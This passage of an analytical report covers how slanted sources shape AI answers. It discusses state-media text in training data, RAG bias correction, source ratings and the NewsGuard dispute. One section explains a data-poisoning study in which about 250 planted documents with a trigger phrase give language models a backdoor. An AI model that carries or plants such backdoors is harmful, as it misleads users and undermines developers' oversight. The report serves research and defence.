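Reducing a source's weight is different from correcting its slant, and the difference is largest when most sources lean the same way. Suppose nine clinics report a success rate of 85%, one careful study finds 55%, and the operator knows from other evidence that clinics overstate success by 30 points.

| Treatment of the clinics' figures | Combined estimate |
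|---|---|
| Full weight | 82% |
| Half weight | 79.5% |
| One-tenth weight | 69.2% |
| Full weight, minus 30 points | 55% |

Even at one-tenth of the normal weight, the clinics make the estimate 14 points too high. Without the careful study, reducing the clinics' weights equally has no effect, because only the clinics are left and the answer is 85% whatever weight they have. Subtracting 30 points from that 85% still gives 55%.

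In a data void, correcting for slant can help where lowering a source's weight cannot, but it is riskier. If clinics overstate success by 15 points and the operator subtracts 30, the answer will be 15 points too low, with no other source to reduce the error. The operator would need good evidence of how much clinics usually exaggerate, perhaps from treatments for which both clinics' claims and trial results exist.

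Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, did test a correction with a direction, although they applied it to a whole RAG system and not to individual publishers. They measured political bias on a scale from −1 for entirely liberal to +1 for entirely conservative, and gender bias from −1 for always male to +1 for always female. They then changed the bias of the embedder, the component that finds documents similar to the question. The bias of the final answers followed a simple pattern:

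**bias of answers = s × bias of embedder + bias of model + noise**

Here s is the model's sensitivity to what it retrieves. If we ignore the noise, the answers are balanced when the embedder's bias equals minus the model's bias divided by s. If the model's bias is −0.3 and s is 0.5, the embedder's bias must be +0.6. If the model's bias is −0.6, the embedder's bias would have to be +1.2, which is outside the scale, so retrieval alone cannot balance the answers.

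The researchers trained 120 embedders with different biases and tested 40 of them with six language models. For all six models, the bias in the answers changed almost linearly with the embedder's bias. The best embedder usually leaned the opposite way from the model, and a small embedder could offset the bias of a model thousands of times its size. Light training was enough to reverse an embedder's bias with little loss of accuracy on a separate set of questions.

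Like a house-effect adjustment, this is a signed correction, but it works by retrieving more documents from the other side. It doesn't measure how far any publisher leans, so it can't turn a clinic's 85% into 55%. Kim and colleagues also chose questions with acceptable answers on both sides, such as naming a famous athlete, where an even balance is a reasonable target. For a false rumour, balancing pages that assert it with pages that deny it would make the answer worse.

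Economic forecasts would allow a closer test of the polling method. A researcher could estimate each forecaster's usual error from past years, subtract it from the new forecasts before the model reads them, and check whether this improves the answers more than giving the same forecasters less weight does.

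## What does slanted text do in training data, and can it be weighted down?

Slanted training text can make a model's answers more favourable to the people who published it. The best evidence concerns Chinese state media, whose wording appears in a large amount of training text. Developers can remove or weight down slanted documents before training, but they have to find them first. Most of the state text that researchers traced was on websites with no obvious link to the government. After training, developers can't subtract a publisher's slant from the model's answers the way a poll averager subtracts a pollster's bias.

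### How much state text is in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had written or selected, which they call "state-coordinated". One contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political ideas.

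The researchers looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents, scored the overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical), and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants checked samples of pairs just above that threshold and judged that in 86% and 95% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source.

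About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. In the same comparison with Chinese Wikipedia, only 0.13% of CulturaX documents matched.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text and gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models produced nearly the real ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary ones, so the result can't be explained by their being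 easier to guess. The models had probably seen the state's wording many times, though the test can't show on which sites.

### From the text to the answers

The ideal experiment would train a large model twice, once with state media and once without, but that would cost too much. Instead, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then briefly trained every copy to follow instructions, using the same mostly English data.

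The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

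The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and two identical models would score about 50%. The experiment may also exaggerate what happens in normal training. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese text that could offset the new articles. The articles also came at the end of training, when text probably has more influence, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. The main result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

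The extra training mostly affected answers in Chinese and in languages with similar writing, such as Japanese, although English answers also shifted a little. If commercial models have learned from the same material, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

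The researchers then used language models as judges so that they could test more systems:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model had the larger gap. The pattern also appeared with 952 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

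### The 37-country comparison

Besides state media, this gap could arise because people may write more warmly about a country in its own language, whoever controls the press. Waight and colleagues therefore asked four models about each of 37 countries, both in English and in the country's national language. Each country is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of that language.

In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or tended slightly the other way. National pride alone should not produce a gap that depends on press freedom. The trend also disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive in some languages than in others.

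This is still a correlation, and countries that control their media differ from others in many ways. The researchers say that no single study is "bullet-proof" and base their case on all six together. That seems reasonable, because the Llama experiment shows that state text can cause the slant, and the commercial tests show the expected kind of slant in products people use. Neither shows how much of the slant in those products comes from state text. The main tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers report similar results when they repeated the phrase test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country comparison with the newest models at the time of publication.

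Censorship may cause part of the effect. A government that controls the press also removes criticism, so the training data lack documents that would have balanced the official ones. Developers can give less weight to scripted text, but reweighting can't restore articles that censors deleted.

### The Pravda network in a web archive

The Pravda network is much newer than Chinese state media, which have published for decades, and there is less evidence that it has influenced training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes its articles easier to collect by publishing a list of its pages for crawlers.

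Each monthly Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion items, so even if one release included all 40,000 pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could still matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

Companies filter Common Crawl and remove duplicates before they use it, so a developer may not have trained on a page that is in the archive. DFRLab looked for evidence of training by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the opening of an archived article and checking whether it could continue word for word. This test could not work for most Pravda articles, because the network published them after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

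Tests of older material had mixed results:

- The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- It could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It knew nothing of the articles on several sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Those sites load their text with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages.

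DFRLab takes the Reliable Russian News result as evidence that archiving is not enough to get text into a model. Meta may have filtered the site out. But models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, so the model's failure to reproduce the pages doesn't prove that they were absent from training or had no effect on the opinions in its answers.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also warns that 250 malicious documents can be enough to compromise a model. The number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The result is important, but it concerns a different kind of attack.

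The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in the training text. Each bad document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They aimed to create a *backdoor* that would make the model produce gibberish when someone used the trigger, but write normally otherwise.

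Souly and colleagues found that an attack using 250 planted documents worked on models of every size they tested, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number needed stayed about the same even when the model saw more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean far more documents for a larger model.

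The trigger phrase appears in only 250 documents, and gibberish follows it in every one, so the model has only one pattern to learn. By contrast, there are a huge number of articles about the war in Ukraine. If there were a million, 250 slanted ones would be 0.025% of the total. The study therefore does not show how many slanted documents it takes to change an answer on a widely covered subject.

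The result from Souly and colleagues may be a better guide to data voids. An invented product or a pilot who never existed has almost no competing text either, so a few hundred documents could plausibly determine what a model learns about it. This is an extrapolation, since they tested whether models would produce gibberish or switch from English to German, not whether they would adopt false beliefs.

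### Random errors and consistent ones

Training, like averaging, may reduce random errors but not shared ones, according to experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random. In others, every problem of a given type had the same kind of error, as if the writer believed a false rule.

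The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gave to all the solutions under comparison:

**P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all the possible wrong solutions]**

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it had a mild preference for the truth. With a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, which means no real preference. (Smaller models had no preference for the truth in either case.)

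These experiments used tiny models and artificial maths problems, and one false rule, which changed only the first step of each solution, did lose out slightly to the correct answer. Krestnikov also tried twice to show that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress, and reports that it failed both times. Still, careless websites make scattered mistakes, which training may partly filter out, while a government that repeats one line everywhere produces the kind of error that survived in most of these experiments.

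### Removing duplicates and weak pages

Developers already remove duplicates from training data, partly because models memorise text that is repeated often. This limits the influence a publisher can gain from exact copies, even if the developer doesn't know who published them.

Removing duplicates doesn't remove most of the state text. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after its creators had already removed duplicates. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, often on pages that combined several pieces of writing. A program that looks for whole duplicate pages will keep these, and it can also miss copies that have been rewritten. If a good encyclopedia article has been copied elsewhere, the program may even delete the original and keep the copy.

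Quality filters remove pages that look like poor training material. Simple ones use fixed rules. Others use a small model to pick out text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia, or a large model to rate how educational each page is. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025) used a leading filter to keep the top-rated 70% of a dataset. This raised a model's average score on ten standard tests only from 55.7% to 56.0%, though an earlier pass of the same filter had already selected that dataset.

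The filter was built to raise test scores, and a slanted page can help with that. State news agencies employ professional writers, and a hospital's promotional page may explain a disease very clearly. Filters like these are probably better at removing badly translated spam than at removing either of those sources. A filter that looks for text resembling an encyclopedia could even favour official prose over a dissident's blog.

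### Weighting by domain

A developer can also keep a site's pages but train the model on them less often. At half weight, for example, a page is half as likely as normal to be selected for training. Existing methods mostly choose weights for broad categories, such as books or Wikipedia, to improve predictions or test scores. In principle, a developer could use the same approach to give known state media less weight.

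Large sites supply so much of the text that a team might cover a lot of it by reviewing many of the biggest ones by hand. In the English dataset that Gao and colleagues used, the top 2% of sites accounted for 65% of the documents.

However, most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX appears outside known Chinese government and news sites. Those sites supplied only 12.2% of the matching documents, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the dataset. The ten domains with the most matches together held about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matching documents, or less than 1%. They included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

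It is easy to calculate how little domain weights would achieve here. If known government and news sites get weight w and everything else gets a weight of 1, the state text's share of the training data becomes

**1.64% × [1 − 0.122(1 − w)] / [1 − 0.0764(1 − w)]**

The fraction divides the remaining state text by all the remaining text. At half weight, the share falls from 1.64% to 1.60%. Removing the sites completely (w = 0) discards one document in thirteen but only lowers the share to 1.56%.

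The 12.2% is probably an underestimate, because Waight and colleagues' list of sites was incomplete. But even a much better list would miss official wording that has spread to company websites and forums. The volume cap in polling works because a firm's polls carry its name, whereas in training data one publisher's words appear under thousands of other names, which can happen without anyone deliberately hiding the connection.

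A more promising approach would be to weight the text itself. Waight and colleagues found the matches by comparing wording, so a developer with the same scripts could reduce the weight of matching passages wherever they appeared. The developer would need a good collection of the original articles for every government or company of concern. This method would also reduce the weight of independent reports that quote an official speech, and it would miss writers who make the same argument in their own words.

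### Labelling text with its source

A developer can tell the model where a slanted document came from instead of removing it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of how well models judge sources, points out that models normally learn from text without this information, so they can tell kinds of sources apart only by clues such as style.

Gao and colleagues' method, called *metadata conditioning*, puts the website's name before each document as a label. The first 90% of training uses these labeled documents, and the model learns to predict the text but not the label. The last 10% uses unlabeled documents so that the model can also work without labels.

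A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on the ten tests. A standard model needed 50% more text to reach the same score. The labels also gave users some control over the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that sounded suitable could also help.

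The average score was still 56.7% when the researchers replaced each site's name with a random string, so the main gain came from labels showing which documents belonged together, whatever the labels said. This is encouraging for correcting slant, because a house effect also depends on grouping. A statistician can measure how firm 17 differs from the others without knowing its name. A model trained with labels could in principle learn that a claim is typical of one source rather than a general fact.

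Gao and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They measured test scores and offensive language, trained each model only once, and did not study how the labels interact with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

In later work, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made training faster, but labels for quality and topic did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. If the same applies to slant, a label naming a page's owner would work better than a general one such as "news" or "company". Labels may also have a drawback for ordinary users, who often ask chatbots short questions. In experiments with an artificial language, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at working out the context from a short prompt.

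Labels have the same weakness as domain weights. When a biotechnology company's website carries a passage from a government script, the label names the company and gives the model no sign that the passage came from the state. If enough sites carry such passages, the model may learn to treat the official line as something that all kinds of people believe.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

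Labels would be more useful if the model also learned which ones to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found early evidence that this can happen without anyone designing it. They gave famous people random nicknames and trained a model in two stages:

1. The model saw statements of who each nickname referred to, along with questions and answers about the nicknames. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the unreliable tag never did.
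2. The model saw statements about new nicknames, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

The researchers then asked about the new nicknames. The model answered better when the statement had carried the reliable tag, so it had absorbed more from the source that had been right before. The questions in the first stage had given it a basis for judging which source was reliable.

The effect was small, although it grew with the size of the model. It weakened when the tags were less consistently right or wrong, as real sources are. One result remains unexplained and is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on trust. When asked directly whom a nickname referred to, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

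More recent work suggests that models pick up the reputations of real publishers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on eight news outlets, and found that the credibility they gave each outlet was related to its score from Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings website. But a good reputation does not guarantee accuracy, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a news site's reliability had almost no effect on how far models moved towards its figures. More training does not necessarily help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models did not steadily get better during pretraining at telling what is true from what merely sounds true.

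This kind of learning also has the same weakness as any reliability score that mixes subjects. A model that learned to rely on a state news agency for sports results might also absorb more of the agency's political claims.

### Why the slant cannot be subtracted

Poll averagers can subtract a firm's lean because they still have each poll and know who published it. If they later change their estimate of the lean, they can redo the calculation in seconds.

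Each training document slightly changes many of the same numbers inside a model, and the effect depends on what the model has already learned. A developer therefore can't isolate the contribution of state media and subtract it. To find out what the model would have been like without state media's documents, the developer would have to retrain it without them.

An experiment like the one with Llama doesn't supply the missing figure either. It shows that one model's answers are more favourable than another's in 80% of comparisons, but that percentage doesn't measure how much slant to remove from a paragraph about Chinese elections. Training a model to avoid the state's wording also wouldn't solve the problem, because people use much of the same wording to describe ordinary events.

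For questions with numerical answers, a developer could estimate the model's overall lean and subtract it, as an analyst might do with a pollster. Suppose a model, answering from memory, overstates the success rates of 20 medical treatments by an average of 12 percentage points compared with clinical trials. The developer could subtract 12 points from its answer about a treatment that has had no trial. The developer wouldn't have to identify the documents that caused the lean. But the method needs known answers to similar questions, and it works only if the lean is about the same for the new treatment.

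### What later training can do

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, although it did not reliably remove it. DFRLab therefore goes too far in stating that once harmful text has influenced a model, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the training that makes a model into a chatbot.

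There is also some direct evidence for slant. In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues tried teaching the models to follow instructions with Chinese translations of the examples instead of the English versions, which somewhat reduced the effect of the scripted articles. They add that companies could hide the gap between languages by translating questions internally or by extensive further training. But giving the same answer in both languages would not make it accurate.

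Adding accurate text is another option, since models seem to learn something from published fact-checks. Krestnikov's results allow a rough estimate of how many corrections are needed. If a model favours consistent claims roughly in proportion to how often they appear in its training data, and 900 documents repeat a falsehood while 100 correct it, the developer would need 800 more corrections to match the falsehoods. Giving each existing correction nine times the normal weight would in theory have the same effect, though the model might just memorise those 100 documents.

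Fact-checks work best against specific claims, such as the invented ban on Truth Social, and less well against a favourable tone or a publisher's omission of certain subjects. The retrained Llama model's description of China as a democratic country was based partly on the state's own definition of democracy, which a fact-checker can't correct by looking up a fact.

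## Who decides which sources count as neutral?

When there is no election result or other known answer to check against, the operator of an AI system has to choose a baseline for measuring slant. Experts' ratings of news outlets are the most developed option. The experts mostly agree with each other, but they could still all share a lean, and American conservatives accuse them of having one. No baseline could be correct for questions of value.

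### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | How people make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Analysts score each outlet against set criteria | The analysts may share a lean |
| Mixed public panel | People from each political camp rate outlets, and researchers average the results | Few people know obscure outlets |
| Wikipedia's source list | Volunteer editors debate a source and record the consensus | Depends on who edits |
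| Language model ratings | A model scores a site, often from its address alone | The model may repeat other people's ratings |
| Average of all sources | The operator treats the typical answer as neutral | Includes the slant of the whole set |

The last option needs no judge, but as in poll averages, it would treat a slanted majority, such as the stem-cell clinics, as neutral.

Wikipedia keeps a list of sources that its editors have repeatedly argued about, with grades from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Some grades depend on the subject. For example, the list has graded Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other news. Chatbots cite Wikipedia so often that the list probably already affects their answers.

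NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes a formal system of expert ratings. Analysts judge each site on nine criteria, which are worth different numbers of points and add up to 100. A site that scores 100 meets all nine. The score therefore describes how a publisher behaves, not the probability that its next claim is true.

It may not matter much which experts an operator picks. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. The paper then combined the sets into a single score for each of 11,520 web domains, using a technique that finds the one scale that best accounts for the variation across them.

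Agreement among raters is good evidence that the ratings aren't one analyst's whim. But raters who share a bias would also agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratings are neutral.

Screening the raters doesn't fully solve this. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* also combine several lists, and the criteria for including a list are public. The rater must have committed to non-partisanship, there must be no evidence that it broke that commitment, and other reputable sources must use its ratings. Applying the last criterion requires already knowing which sources are reputable.

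### Does the public agree with the experts?

An obvious way to check experts' ratings of news sources is to compare them with those of a politically mixed panel. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, describe an experiment by Pennycook and Rand that did this. People's ratings followed their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with the experts' ratings.

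But the combined figure can hide a large disagreement. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared surveys of the public with Media Bias/Fact Check's expert ratings for 27 American outlets in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. A correlation of 1 would mean a group ranked the outlets in the same order as the experts.

| Group | Correlation with experts on credibility | Correlation with experts on political lean |
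|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Independents | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | −0.47 | 0.75 |

The Republican figure for credibility was not statistically significant, but it is very different from the other two. The correlation across the whole public was 0.70, so an operator who looked only at the total would conclude that the public endorses the experts. Germany had a similar split across 20 outlets, with a correlation of 0.86 among people who agree with the mainstream media and −0.08 among those who reject them.

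These groups and the experts answered slightly different questions. Respondents to the American survey said which outlets they trust, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets on factual reporting. A reader can distrust an accurate outlet because of the stories it chooses to cover.

The last column is more encouraging for anyone who wants to correct for slant, because it shows that Republicans, Democrats and experts largely agree on how outlets rank from left to right. The correlation between their rankings doesn't depend on where they place the centre, so they could still disagree about that.

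Another approach is to judge a site by who reads it instead of asking people for their opinions. Nieman Lab describes a study of 3,765 news sites that used the web traffic of 6,890 Americans. The researchers argue that an ideologically diverse audience is a sign of quality, but they measured quality with NewsGuard's scores, so their result can't serve as an independent check on NewsGuard. Nieman Lab also notes that nobody has yet shown that crowd ratings can withstand manipulation.

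### Asking a language model

Experts cannot rate every website, but a language model can rate thousands in an afternoon. In the 2025 version of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 for each. The models could also label a site as unknown. Only 41% of the sites received a score from all nine models.

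Some scores were for the wrong organisation. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. The average correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between a model and the experts' combined ratings. If each of n models has correlation a with the experts and correlation b with every other model, then the correlation between the models' average and the experts is roughly

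**a × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)b])**

With these figures, averaging all nine models would raise the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.55, and averaging a thousand similar models would raise it to 0.56. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they were trained on much of the same text.

Seven of the nine models also favoured left-leaning outlets. Yang and Menczer measured this by subtracting the experts' rating of each outlet from the model's, so the result depends on whether the experts are neutral. Suppose experts rate left-leaning outlets 10 points higher than right-leaning ones on average, and a model rates them 15 points higher. The model's measured lean is then 5 points. Its true lean is 15 points if the two groups of outlets are equally reliable, and zero if left-leaning outlets really are 15 points more reliable.

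The baseline is also easy to change. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. Averaging a model's ratings as a Democrat and as a Republican was usually more accurate than using either alone, at least by the experts' standard.

More recent results look better. In a study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, three models' credibility ratings of American outlets had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 with experts' ratings. The reason for the improvement is unclear, since the study covered far fewer outlets and compared the models with a single rater. The models may also have memorised the ratings. One of the study's rating sources appeared by name in 1.8% of the explanations from GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, and occasionally in Llama's.

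If a model learned its ratings from the experts, its agreement with them adds no new evidence. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could manipulate future models by publishing fake reviews of news sites for them to learn from.

### A false story in a highly rated newspaper

Even a perfectly fair rating of an outlet would not settle whether a particular story is true. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, gives an example from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, citing a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that showed a plane icon above Iran.

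The flights in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline has a minority stake. NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed this.

But The Telegraph, a British newspaper that NewsGuard rated 75, and the Australian site News.com.au, rated 100, had both carried the claim. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The AI company Perplexity's automated account on X also endorsed the claim, citing "multiple credible reports".

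A system that weighted sources by their ratings would probably have made the same mistake, trusting two well-rated newspapers over a correct notice on an airline's own website. The flight history, which anyone could check, settled the matter. Ratings are a useful starting point, but evidence about the claim itself should be able to outweigh them.

Filtering by rating has the same limit. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, reports that NewsGuard's chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources that its journalists rate as generally reliable. That should keep out the Pravda network, but not necessarily a false story in a reputable newspaper.

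### Do ratings silence people who are right?

The best-known critics of outlet ratings are American conservatives. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. There are also critics on the left, such as the website Consortium News, which sued NewsGuard over the low rating it received.

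Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, reports that NewsGuard scored liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The gap alone doesn't show whether the raters are biased, the liberal outlets in the comparison were more reliable, or both. A better test would draw checkable claims at random from both groups of outlets and have people from both parties judge their accuracy without knowing who published them.

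*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) extends the objection to AI, because NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies. Its main example is that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. China Daily's score could still be low if Newsmax's is very low. But a single score hides how reliable China Daily is on subjects where the Chinese state has a stake, such as Taiwan.

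Sibarium also notes that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". Other newspapers later authenticated some of the laptop's emails. Brill's remark was not a rating, but it illustrates the critics' fear that an outlet will look unreliable if it reports something true before others confirm it.

This fear has some basis. Suppose a low-rated site contradicts the well-rated outlets on 100 questions and is right on ten. A system that always sides with the well-rated outlets gets 90 right. But it gets the other ten wrong, and users who see only its answers can't notice the errors.

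Defenders of ratings have several replies:

- **Published criteria** let an outlet say exactly which judgement it disputes. They don't remove the judgement, because analysts still decide whether a site meets each one.
- **Appeals** can correct factual mistakes about an outlet, although they offer less protection if the rater also decides the appeal.
- **Ratings by subject** would deal with much of the China Daily problem, at the cost of leaving less evidence for each rating.
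- **Showing the disagreement** lets users judge a minority claim for themselves. In the example of 100 questions, it would give them a chance of spotting the ten errors.

NewsGuard argues that its ratings are speech and that they inform readers without blocking anything. That is a good defence of a score shown next to a search result, because readers can ignore it. The defence is weaker when an AI system uses the score to drop a page before the reader sees it. Still, every system has to leave out most pages, and ranking by popularity or similarity also keeps some people from being heard.

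In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the Consortium News lawsuit partly on the grounds that the statements it challenged were "expressions of opinion". That reasoning protects a company's right to publish such statements, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to treat ratings as neutral measurements.

### The US government's dispute with NewsGuard

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages but objected to the order's scope. The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing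 it for its journalism.

The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April. It said a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. Under that settlement, the groups may not direct advertisers' spending according to views about the accuracy of news reporting unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. NewsGuard says the settlement increased the harm to its business.

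The judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges also asked about the harm. No ruling had been reported by early December.

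The case is unlikely to show whether the ratings are fair, whoever wins. The courts are deciding what the government may do to a company that publishes ratings, so the FTC could lose even if every rating were biased.

The FTC may also start to judge AI answers directly. In July 2026 it invited comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a fierce critic of Ferguson, expects the agency to use the statement to punish companies whose systems give "woke" answers. Even if he is wrong, governments are a poor choice of baseline whichever party is in power, because they are strategic sources on many of the questions people ask chatbots.

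### When there is no right answer to correct towards

A good trial can show that a baseline is wrong about how often an injection helps an arthritic knee, because that is a question of fact. Whether a 55% chance of improvement is worth the price is a value judgment that depends on the patient's savings, pain and attitude to risk.

House-effect corrections assume that every source is trying to measure the same true quantity. On a question of value, an operator can still measure how publishers differ, but there is no true quantity to correct them towards. The average of their opinions shows only what publishers think. The operator could survey the public, but a majority can be wrong about what is right, and the majority view in one country may be a minority view in another.

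The best a system can do with such questions is to represent the main positions fairly. The operator can test parts of this by asking people who hold a view whether they accept the system's summary of it, comparing the system's claims about how many people share that view with surveys, and checking the factual claims within each argument. A volume cap is still useful, because a campaign group's five hundredth page seldom adds a new argument.

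Other choices have no neutral solution. If a system gives every position equal space, a tiny group can seem to represent half the country. If it divides space by popularity, an unpopular view that deserves a hearing may get a single line. An operator has to choose a rule, and can at least tell users what it is.

Many questions mix facts and values. Whether a city should raise its minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, which researchers can estimate, and partly on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else. A system that treated the whole question as a matter of opinion would fail to answer the part that evidence can answer.

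The operator should treat a clinic's success rate as a fact, even if nobody has measured it properly yet, because following up all of the clinic's patients would show how many had improved. Describing the rate as a matter of debate and giving both sides equal space would be a mistake that benefits some publishers, such as a clinic with no trial evidence.

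## How do publishers adapt once they know the correction?

Publishers that know how a system corrects for slant can exaggerate more, open new websites with no track record, or get their claims into sources that the system already rates as reliable. Companies also have a growing body of research on how to write pages that AI systems will quote. The obvious defence against new websites is to treat them as less reliable. This also penalises honest newcomers, but in at least one economic model no other defence works much better.

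### When exaggeration is free

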